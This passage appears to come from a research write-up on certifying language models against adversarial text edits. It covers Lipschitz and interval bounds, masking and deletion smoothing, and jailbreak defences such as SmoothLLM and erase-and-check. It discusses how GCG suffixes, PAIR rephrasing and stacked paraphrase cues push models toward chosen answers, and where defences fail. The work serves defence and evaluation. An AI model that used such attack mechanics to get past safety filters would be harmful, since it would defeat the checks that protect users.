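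The certificate also underestimates how many edits are safe when edits differ in strength. Suppose the effects of rewording twenty sentences add exactly. One sentence can move the margin by 2 nats, and each of the others can move it by 0.1. Any ten changes are safe, since they move the margin by at most 2.9 nats. But K is 2, so the formula guarantees safety against only one change. The formula is exact only if the effects add and every edit is equally strong.

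### A constant for character edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculated K for a small text classifier, counting each inserted, deleted or replaced character as one unit of change. Their method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the text, compute a vector at each position and add the vectors up.

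The input is a sequence of one-hot vectors, one per character, each with a single 1 marking which character it is and zeros elsewhere. Edit distance compares such sequences easily, but after the first layer the vectors contain arbitrary numbers, and two of them are almost never exactly equal. The researchers therefore used the ERP distance, which takes into account the size of each change. Replacing a vector adds the length of the difference between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting one adds its own length. The distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. For example, the distance between (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) is 1, because deleting the 1 gives the smallest total.

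With one measure of distance for the whole network, they could bound each layer separately:

- For the embedding layer, which turns characters into vectors, the constant is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices for all positions in the window. With a window of ten characters, one changed character can affect ten outputs.
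- For the final layer, it is the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

K is the product of the layers' constants. If these are 2, 3 and 0.5, K is 3, and a text with a margin of 4 is safe against one edit.

Ordinary training produces constants far too large for this to work. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an ordinary network reached 87.2% accuracy with a K of 129. Certifying a single edit would require a margin of more than 129 nats, or a probability of error below 1 in 10^56, and the method certified none of the network's answers.

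LipsLev therefore divides the output of every layer by that layer's constant throughout training, which keeps K at or below 1. Training must then find weights that give a large margin relative to the effect of one edit. Dividing a finished network's scores by K would not help, because the margin would shrink by the same factor. On SST-2, dividing during training lowered accuracy to 66.6%, but the method could then certify 7.2% of the answers. When a penalty on K was added to ordinary training instead, the resulting networks either remained almost impossible to certify or gave nearly every text the same label.

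The results were better on AG-News, a set of short news items that the network sorts by topic. The network classified 74.80% of unedited items correctly.

| Characters edited | Correct under attack | Correct on every possible edit | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | not computed | 13.93% |

The researchers found the exact figure for one edit by brute force, running the network on up to 85,686 altered versions of each item. LipsLev certified about five-eighths of the items that were safe. It took about a hundredth of a second per item, roughly 3,000 times less than brute force, but brute force is still feasible for one edit and is more accurate. LipsLev becomes useful at two edits, where there can be billions of versions to check. The true figure for two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

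Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified AG-News items averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute. The network sums its vectors over the whole text, so a longer text can build up a larger margin while the limit on each edit's effect stays the same.

### Interval bounds when every word can change

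A budget of one or two characters is small compared with the twenty reworded sentences in the stacking experiments. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead lets an attacker change every word at once, but each only to one of up to eight similar words. The median film review in its IMDB dataset had 10^31 permitted versions.

Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and highest possible value for every number in the network, starting with the word vectors. If the permitted words at some position have first coordinates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, that coordinate lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The method then works out the interval for each number in the next layer, and continues layer by layer up to the final score. If the worst score in the final interval still gives the right answer, no combination of permitted substitutions can change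 that answer.

For a weighted sum, the rule is

half-width of the output = Σ |weight| × half-width of the input

This is the worst-case shift from the linear explanation of adversarial images, except that each input has its own ε. Interval propagation applies it at every layer.

The intervals become too wide because they don't record how numbers depend on each other. Suppose a and b are both copies of an input x that lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but the rule gives an interval from −1 to 1, as if a could be 1 while b was 0. Later layers start from these impossible combinations and add more. If each layer doubled the excess width, twelve layers would multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no certified accuracy for this method on BERT, a twelve-layer language model, because the bounds grew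 exponentially with depth.

In shallow networks, training can keep the intervals narrow. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The next table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Training | Accuracy on original reviews | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
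| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy almost disappeared, so the bounds were nearly exact for this network. Training on four random rewordings of each review was much less effective, with 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy.

The attack sometimes fooled the ordinary network by changing two words and sometimes needed many more, up to 15 in one example. Against the network trained with interval bounds, it either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed completely. Training had nearly eliminated the errors that came from combining many small changes. This is good evidence that accumulation isn't inevitable in text, though it comes only from a small classifier and a fixed list of synonyms.

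A simpler solution would be to give all similar words the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that this fails because if A is similar to B and B to C, all three need the same vector. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Interval bounds are harder to use for typos. If any character can become any other at any position, the starting intervals contain every text of the same length. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) certified character replacements, but only with nearby keys on the keyboard. Under that restriction, a single replacement could produce at most 722 versions of an AG-News item. Intervals also require a fixed number of positions, so they don't naturally cover insertions and deletions.

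### Sloped bounds for transformers

Newer methods for transformers replace the two fixed limits on each number in the network with upper and lower bounds that are weighted sums of the inputs. In the example above, a and b are both bounded by x, so x cancels and the bounds on a − b are zero.

Attention is harder to bound in this way. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying numbers computed from the first token (its query) by numbers computed from the second (its key), and an edit can change both. If a query number q and a key number k each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. Either limit is a valid sloped bound, but each is loose when the other number is small. The smaller of the two would be a tighter bound, but it bends where q equals k, and carrying all the bends through the network would take exponentially more computation.

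In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of the two limits, (1 − α)·q + α·k, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and search for the values of α that give the best final guarantee. They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on the four-layer TinyBERT, allowing a small change to a single word's vector. The certified radius was about the same as that of the best earlier method with one layer, but up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT.

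These are the largest improvements reported, not typical ones. The standard models also used a simplified normalisation step, without the division that makes ordinary normalisation nonlinear. More importantly, the radius measures distance in the space of word vectors, so many certified regions may contain no other word.

It can be hard to tell whether a small radius is due to a fragile model or a loose method. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) addresses this for a single attention head. The paper proves that, even with only two tokens, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if the query can vary and each coordinate of the token vectors has its own range, so no known efficient method always works. If the query is fixed, or if each token can only be replaced by tokens from a list, the worst case can be found exactly and efficiently.

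The second exception closely matches word substitution, but it doesn't solve the problem for a whole model. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on many words, so the next layer no longer receives one of a few listed vectors there.

Ataei also proves that methods which bound one operation at a time are systematically loose, because they add up the largest curvature error of every operation as if all those errors could be largest on the same input. There may be no such input. The simple certificate makes the same kind of assumption about edits. Ataei's method instead bounds the operations of a head jointly. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than sloped-bound methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each test covered one head in isolation, so the results do not certify GPT-2's answers.

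### Why attention has no fixed constant

LipsLev needs a Lipschitz constant for every layer, and standard attention doesn't have one. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that attention's output can change arbitrarily fast if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The cause is again the multiplication of queries and keys, not the softmax function, which Luo and colleagues show has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

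To see why, take three tokens represented by the numbers 0, R and −R, and let the attention score between two tokens be their product. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards R. When R is larger, the attention shifts faster and each bit of shifted attention changes the output more. The slope of the output at 0 is 2R²/3 + 1/3.

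| R | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

No finite K covers every R. Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, L2 attention, which scores tokens by the distance between them instead of their product. It has a finite constant if queries and keys use the same weights. According to *LipsFormer* (2023), a paper on image transformers with bounded constants, that restriction reduces performance.

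In practice, the normalisation steps in a transformer keep the inputs to attention within a limited range. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that the constant is then finite but can grow with the square root of the number of tokens, n. In the worst case, a large share of the tokens attend to the same one. Changing that token changes all their outputs by a similar amount, and the Euclidean length of n equal changes is √n times the length of one.

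On extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* of up to 100 tokens, the constant for attention layers in BERT grew at roughly the fourth root of n, more slowly than the worst-case rate of √n. If both rates continued, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the worst-case constant by 10 and the typical one by about 3. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the vectors were larger in longer texts.

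### Training language models with an enforced constant

Even if each attention layer had a modest constant, the constants would multiply across layers. A transformer block adds its result to its input, so a block with a constant of 1 can produce a sum with a constant of 2. A 36-layer model has 72 blocks (one attention and one feed-forward block per layer), so their combined constant could be 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. *LipsFormer* divides each block's contribution by the number of blocks, which reduces the combined constant in this example to (1 + 1/72)^72, or about 2.7. The method only works if the blocks' own constants stay small during training.

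In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound by limiting the size of every weight matrix after each training step. They also removed the normalisation steps and changed how attention scores are scaled so that they could calculate a bound for the whole network. This worked well for small networks, such as a 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare, which had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the text correctly. In a separate test on small images, two simple networks were both about 45% accurate, but the one with a bound of 15 withstood attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,619.

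The method was much less successful for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Guaranteed bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched an ordinary model's accuracy also needed four times as much training text. Its bound of 10^264 is useless as a guarantee, but it doesn't mean the model is that sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case the bound allows. The bound multiplies the worst case of every layer, and nobody has shown that one input can cause all of them.

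Even the bound of 10 protects little against changes in wording. In the paper's measure, token vectors have a size of at most 1, so replacing a token can move the input by up to 2 and the output by up to 20. The measure also records only the largest change at any position, so it doesn't distinguish replacing one token from replacing all of them.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

The most complex networks in these tests of whole-model verification had six layers, while Qwen3-8B has 36 and is far smaller than a frontier model. Faster computers alone won't close the gap, because the bounds become looser with every layer. Certificates based on random sampling avoid this problem by treating the model as a black box.

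Tokenizers are another obstacle, because LipsLev works on single characters and one typo can change several tokens. A character-level certificate for a language model would also need a constant for the tokenizer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and add that transformers without tokenizers have done poorly on character-level classification.

Almost all of these certificates also apply only to classifiers, which assign each text one label. A chatbot chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and each choice affects the next. To guarantee that its whole answer stays the same, a certificate would have to hold at every step, including steps where two words are almost equally likely and the margin is close to zero. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful results for tasks such as translation, where the output is also text.

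Better bounds would not help where the model really is fragile. In the six-sentence walking story, at least one paraphrase must move Qwen3-8B's log-odds by 3.75 nats or more, so K is at least 3.75 if one edit means one reworded sentence. The model's margin on the original story is 2.75 nats, so even with the exact K, the formula would not guarantee that the answer survives rewording one sentence. Unless further training first made the model less sensitive, the formula could give that guarantee only for answers the model gave a probability above 97.7%.

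## Certificates from random sampling and erasure

Certificates based on random sampling come from randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Any guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's answer to the original prompt. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the approach for images in 2019 by adding noise to the pixels. Most versions for text hide or delete words instead.

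### Hiding words at random

Suppose a prompt has n words. Each copy shows the model k of them, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. An attacker then replaces r of the words. If a copy hides all r of those positions, it is the same text as before the attack, so the model gives the same answer. Of the C(n, k) ways to choose the visible words, C(n − r, k) avoid every changed one. The chance that a copy misses the whole attack is therefore

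miss = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Let p be the share of copies that gave the winning answer before the attack. At worst, every copy that contains a changed word switches to another answer, which lowers p by at most 1 − miss. The winner keeps its majority if

p − (1 − miss) > 1/2

When a prompt has 200 words and each copy shows 10 of them, an attacker who changes 13 words leaves a copy with a 50.2% chance of showing none of the changed words, so the certificate holds only if p is at least 99.76%. With 14 changed words the chance falls to 47.6%, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Near-perfect agreement therefore certifies at most 13 changed words, and 90% agreement certifies nine.

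Nobody can run all the possible copies, so we have to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all agree, we can be 95% confident only that p is above 99.70%, which certifies 12 words. Certifying a thirteenth word takes more than 1,200 copies that all agree.

Showing the model more words makes its answers better but weakens the certificate.

| Words visible, out of 200 | Most changed words that a unanimous vote can certify |
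|---|---|
| 2 | 58 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 |

The chance of missing the attack is 1 − r/n with one visible word and lower with more. This kind of certificate can therefore never cover an attack that changes half the words or more. Rewording every sentence of the walking story usually changes more than half its words.

### Larger radii and the assumptions behind them

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to certify more changes by altering the text less destructively. A language model first ranks the input words by importance, and the method keeps only a fixed number of them. It then replaces random words with synonyms instead of masks, groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group.

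They tested the method on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies of each input. The next table shows the average number of changed words that each method certified. Two of the three tasks are classification, and the third, GSM8K, is a set of school math problems.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG-News (topics) | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Masks filled in by a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
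| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT takes synonyms mainly from a dictionary, which made it about 6.8 times as fast as having a language model fill in the masks, but each answer still takes a thousand runs of the model being certified. The radii also varied a lot, and on SST-2 their standard deviation was as large as their average.

Even these small radii depend on an assumption about the copies that contain changed words. The worst-case formula counts all of them as switching their answers, but CluCERT multiplies the possible loss by a factor γ between 0 and 1, in practice roughly p. In the 200-word example with 90% agreement, this raises the certified number of words from nine to 11. The factor is valid only if those copies were no more likely than others to give the winning answer. An attacker would pick words for which this is false, such as the one word that makes a review positive.

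There are two further gaps. First, the radius counts words in the shortened input, but an attacker who edits the full text could also change which words are kept. Second, the proof requires that a copy hiding every changed word be the same before and after the attack. This can fail if the synonyms depend on the hidden words, as they do in Wang and colleagues' example. After an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite", a copy that hides that position may contain a synonym of "polite".

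Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertMoE* that attacks often break certificates of this type on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. They used two existing masking methods to certify three such models' answers on 100 film-review sentences, then attacked the certified answers, changing no more words than the certificates covered. The attacks overturned 33% to 39% of the certified answers, depending on the model and method, although the certificates were supposed to hold with 90% confidence.

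They attribute this to the router, because changing a word can send tokens through different subnetworks. But the masking argument works for any fixed rule that turns text into an answer, so routing alone can't invalidate it. A simpler explanation is that the experiments left 80% of the words visible, so a single changed word appears in about 80% of the copies and the worst-case formula certifies nothing. The certificates must have relied on an estimated factor like γ, which was probably too optimistic.

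A separate check on the routing lowered the failure rate to 0–12%. It also cut the share of sentences that received a certificate from 86–96% to 22–64%, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting doubtful cases.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii for a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to recognise harmful requests from partial text. Each copy of the prompt hides some of the user's tokens by stopping the model from attending to them. The system instructions and formatting stay visible, and the guarantee assumes that an attacker can't change them. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the defence cut the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided search for suffixes, from 84.2%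 to 1.2%. The reported average certified radius was 14.6 tokens.

That radius does not follow from the proof. The theorem requires the gap between the top two answers' shares to exceed 1 − 2·miss, but the proof gives 2·(1 − miss), which for two answers matches the masking formula above. The theorem's condition is wrong. For example, if half the tokens are visible and the attacker changes one, miss is 1/2, so the theorem would certify a 51% to 49% vote. But the changed token appears in half of the copies and could flip the answers on all of those copies.

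With 70% of the tokens visible, miss is 0.3 for a single changed token. The correct condition then requires a gap of more than 1.4, which is impossible because shares can't differ by more than 1. Even the theorem's own condition would allow at most seven changed tokens with the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues used. The measured drop in GCG's success doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is evidence only of empirical robustness.

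Hiding more text would make a valid certificate possible. With 10% of the tokens visible, a unanimous vote could certify about six changes. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, was 34% at that setting, compared with 68% with 70% of the tokens visible.

### Deleting words to cover insertions

Masking covers replaced words but not inserted or removed ones, because adding or removing a word shifts every later position. *RS-Del* (2023) solves this by deleting tokens from each copy and joining the tokens that remain. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method from two classes to many. It deletes each token independently with a fixed probability d.

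Random deletion alone is enough to cover every kind of edit. Suppose an attacker makes r edits. Each inserted token can disappear through deletion. So can each original token that the attacker removed or replaced, along with its replacement. If we match up the random choices for the original and edited texts, all traces of the r edits disappear with probability d^r, and what remains of the two texts is identical. The winner keeps its majority if

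p − (1 − d^r) > 1/2

If d is 0.95, a unanimous vote certifies 13 edits, because 0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488. Masking with 10 of 200 words visible certifies the same number, since both methods leave about 5% of the text. But the deletion certificate also covers insertions and deletions, and its radius does not depend on the length of the text.

Input length still affects accuracy. Deleting 95% of the tokens leaves about 50 in a 1,000-token article but about one in a 20-token review. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore adapts the deletion rate to the input.

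*CERT-ED* counts edits to tokens, not characters. A typo that splits one token into three counts as three edits, so five such typos could exceed a budget of 13. The typo story has room for twenty typos, one in each sentence.

### Voting against jailbreaks

Running a chatbot on thousands of copies of a prompt takes a lot of compute, and open-ended answers have no short list of labels to vote on. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reduces the vote to whether a response is a jailbreak. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, and a judging program decides whether each response is objectionable. The user gets one of the responses with the majority verdict.

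If each copy independently has a probability α of producing a harmless response, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

| Chance that one copy is harmless (α) | Chance that the defence holds with 10 copies |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 83.4% |
| 40% | 36.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% |

Ties count as successes. Voting raises the chance of success when α is high and lowers it when α is low, so the defense depends on whether random changes usually disable the attack.

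Robey and colleagues assume that a jailbreak suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. They call this k-instability. For Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Randomly changing 10% of the characters alters 16, of which about nine fall in the suffix. If k is 8, the attack fails on each altered copy of the prompt about 78% of the time, and ten copies are enough for the defense to reach a 99% success rate.

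The premise fits GCG's suffixes fairly well. Without a defence, they broke Vicuna, an open chat model, 98% of the time and Llama 2 about half the time. Replacing a random 10% of a suffix's characters reduced both rates below 1%, as did the full defence with more than six copies. The defence lowered accuracy moderately. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies reduced Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%.

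PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to rephrase a request until another model complies, was harder to stop. The defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, and a reader can usually understand prose despite a few wrong letters.

The formula covers only attacks that satisfy the premise, whereas a masking certificate covers every attack up to some size. An attacker can look for an attack that violates the premise.

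### Making the premise probabilistic

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no sharp threshold. The success rate of the attacks instead fell off exponentially. For randomly replaced characters in GCG's suffixes for Llama 2, it followed

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. The curve never reaches zero, so no value of k satisfies the original premise. They replaced it with a weaker one in which an attack still succeeds with a probability of at most ε after k or more changes. Each copy is then harmless with a probability of at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more changes land in the suffix.

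In their worked case, an organisation wants the defence to hold 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters puts at least six changes in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. With the ten copies they recommend, the binomial formula gives a success rate above 99.99%.

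That figure is too optimistic unless all suffixes carry a similar risk, because the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. A 5% success rate could mean that every suffix survives 5% of random changes, in which case voting almost eliminates the risk. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive nearly every change, in which case the defence fails on those prompts however many copies it uses. An attacker who kept only those suffixes would succeed far more often than average.

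Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. They also expect PAIR to need a higher k than GCG for the same ε.

### Erasing what an attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee without assuming anything about fragility. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, then runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

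If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. The method therefore detects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original as harmful, whichever tokens were added. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. A small DistilBERT-based classifier trained for the task correctly classified all 120 requests held back for testing.

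The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The next table gives the numbers for a 100-token prompt when d is 20.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered | more than 5 × 10^20 |

The last number is so large because the method must try every subset of positions. There are C(100, 20), or about 5 × 10^20, ways to erase exactly 20 tokens, and a filter that checked a million versions a second would need more than 15 million years to check them all. The DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt when allowing for up to two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six.

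Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. When d was 20 and additions could only come at the end, the method still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when additions could be anywhere.

Erase-and-check would not protect the answer to the moral question in the walking story. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee covers only added tokens, but a paraphrase replaces words, and deleting tokens from it doesn't restore the original wording. The method also rejects a prompt if any version it checks looks harmful. This works because only one kind of error matters much, since few people would try to make a harmless request look harmful. No equivalent rule exists for a question that can be pushed towards either "yes" or "no".

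### Cues that survive small random changes

The additive model suggests that stacked cues would violate SmoothLLM's premise. Suppose a model's log-odds of "yes" are −5 with typical wording, and choosing the wording of 20 sentences raises them by 10 nats, half a nat per sentence. If a defender replaces two of the sentences with random paraphrases, the log-odds fall by only about 1 nat, from +5 to +4.

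| Sentences replaced at random | Log-odds of "yes" (nats) | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | +5 | 99.3% |
| 2 of 20 | +4 | 98.2% |
| 5 of 20 | +2.5 | 92.4% |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 15 of 20 | −2.5 | 7.6% |

These are averages, because the new sentences have effects of their own. With two sentences replaced, each copy gives the original answer "no" only about 2% of the time, and a vote over ten copies gives it far less often. Voting would help only if the defender replaced more than half of the sentences. A prompt that depended on one powerful sentence would be more fragile, but only in the copies where that sentence was replaced.

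Nobody appears to have tested this inference by running SmoothLLM or a similar defence on stacked prompts. The closest evidence comes from Boix-Adsera and Tessler, who tested prompts in which only some of the cues pushed in the chosen direction, as would happen if a few sentences of a stacked prompt were randomised. The additive predictions generally held. The halved success rate of PAIR is also consistent with the inference, but PAIR's prompts openly argue for a response, so they are a poor model for faint cues.

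GCG's suffixes may be fragile for reasons that don't apply to paraphrases. A search that stops as soon as the model complies leaves little margin, so losing a small part of the effect can undo the attack. Changing 10% of the characters also damages about a third of four-letter tokens. The tokens of a suffix may work only in combination, which would make their effects far from additive.

SmoothLLM, however, changes characters rather than whole sentences. If it altered 10% of the characters, it would make about four changes in a 40-letter sentence, so it would alter nearly every sentence of the story. This might mask cues that consist of single typos. It might leave the effect of a paraphrase mostly intact, or add a shift of its own, because every altered copy would be full of errors. The additive model can't predict which of these would happen, since its effects were measured on sentences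 that hadn't been altered this way.

Heavy masking should work much better against stacked cues. If each copy showed the full question but only two of the 20 sentences, the cues would add about 1 nat instead of 10, and the vote would stay at "no" as long as the masks themselves had little effect. But the masking formula, applied to sentences instead of words, would certify the answer against changes to only five sentences. This is because the certificate must hold even if any one changed sentence could flip the answer by itself, which the additive model rules out here.

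The approach also works only because the story is irrelevant to the question. If the question were about a contract or a medical record, hiding nine-tenths of the text would remove the evidence needed to answer it along with the cues.

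## What a guarantee for text would have to bound

For images, a small limit on pixel changes is a proxy for a person seeing no difference. The limit excludes many harmless changes, such as shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel, but almost never allows a change that should alter the label.

A limit on the number of edits is a poor bound for text because it can allow edits that reverse the meaning and exclude edits that preserve it. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one inserted word, and a model that recommends a drug should respond to that word. A certificate that the recommendation stays the same after any single insertion would prove that the model ignores it. A paraphrase of the sentence may change every word, but the recommendation should stay the same.

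### Five ways to set the budget

| Budget | What it covers | What it misses or wrongly admits | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited characters | typos, missing full stops | misses paraphrases; admits "now" to "not" | yes, exactly |
| Words replaced from synonym lists | any number of one-word swaps | misses reordering and changes of length; admits synonyms that don't fit the context | yes, once someone has fixed the lists |
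| Length of inserted text | added suffixes and passages, whatever they contain | misses any rewording of the original | yes, by counting tokens |
| Rewordings with the same meaning | all faithful paraphrases | misses irrelevant content, such as a different list of animals | no, it takes a person's or a model's judgment |
| Bits of choice | every kind of cue, on one scale | ignores how far each choice moves the answer | only if a designer fixes the options |

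The fourth budget comes closest to what users want, but it is the only one of the five without an exact test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that even a vague event such as "the model writes buggy code" becomes precise if we define it as GPT-4 answering "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs. We could similarly define the permitted rewordings as those that a fixed judging model accepts. The guarantee would then be exact, but only relative to the judging model's decisions. The SECA experiments showed that a judging model can accept rewordings that alter the meaning, so a model could fail such a guarantee by responding correctly to a change in meaning.

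### One story in 10^20 versions

The twenty-sentence walking story shows how far edit counts fall short. Boix-Adsera and Tessler wrote ten wordings of every sentence, so we can count the edits. If each inserted, deleted or replaced word counts as one edit, a random version differs from the original by about 48 edits in the first ten sentences, which total only 71 words.

The voting certificates in the previous section certified up to 13 edits when each copy kept about 5% of the text. Even if every alternative wording in the last ten sentences took only one edit, only about 3 versions in 100 million would be within 13 edits of the original. Masking all but two of the story's 146 words could in theory certify 42 replaced words, but that is still fewer than 48, and few models could answer much from two words.

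A larger radius would not solve the problem. A budget of 100 word edits would cover most versions of the walk, but it would also cover a story about a robbery. That might be acceptable when the story is irrelevant, since the moral question should get the same answer either way, but not when the text is a contract or a medical record, where the edits could change the correct answer.

Synonym lists do little better, because only 30 of the 90 alternative wordings of the first ten sentences replace words one for one and leave the rest in place. The other 60 change the order or number of words. Nine of the 30 are versions of a single sentence, in which the sunlight "filtered", "sifted" or "streamed" through the canopy.

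The template is a better budget than any of these counts. A person can't read 10^20 stories but can read 200 sentences and remove the unfaithful ones. For example, "A cool and fresh breeze characterized the morning air" adds a breeze to a sentence that only described the air. If each remaining wording is faithful by itself and doesn't clash with the others, every combination is faithful too. The guarantee would not cover wordings that nobody listed, but it would cover changes to every sentence at once.

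### A worst-case bound from an additive model

Running the model on every version would settle the matter, but at a million prompts a second it would take about three million years. An additive model offers a shortcut. Let β₀ be its constant and βᵢ(u) its estimate of the effect of wording u in slot i. Let E be the largest difference, over all versions, between the model's real log-odds and the additive prediction. Then

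highest log-odds of "yes" ≤ β₀ + Σᵢ maxᵤ βᵢ(u) + E

The middle term is the sum of the contributions from the most favourable wording in each slot, which a computer can calculate instantly. Suppose that β₀ is −7 and these wordings add 5 nats in total. The sum is then at most −2, so no version can turn the answer from "no" to "yes" as long as E is below 2.

E is hard to bound because a good average fit doesn't limit the largest error. Even if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 0.35 nats, several hundred billion of the 10^20 versions would exceed the prediction by more than 2 nats. Of these, only versions with predicted log-odds already near the maximum could change the answer, but a guarantee has to rule out every such change.

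Sampling can't guarantee that no version has a large error. If 12,000 random versions all have errors below 2 nats, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 12,000 of all versions have larger ones, but that could still be 2.5 × 10^16 versions. Ruling out even one exception this way would take more samples than there are versions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has made this kind of caution a principle. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a function of n bits that returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the function's average as 1. ARC wants an estimator that counts only those hundred inputs and returns 100/2^n, unless there is a structural reason to expect the same result elsewhere. This refusal to generalise may seem excessive for an average, because random samples are representative,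 but it is necessary for a maximum, because the worst input need not resemble any of the samples.

One of the two remaining ways to find E is to measure every version of the prompt, which works for small templates. Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran all 1,024 versions of a ten-animal list and found the exact extremes, which amounts to a certificate for that list and question. The other way is to derive E from how wordings interact. If they interacted only in pairs, 15,571 numbers would describe all 10^20 versions of the story exactly. But larger groups also interact, at least in the animal lists, so a proof would need a limit on their combined effect. That limit would have to come from the model's weights, and existing methods give limits that are far too loose for a model of this size.

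### Guarantees about probability

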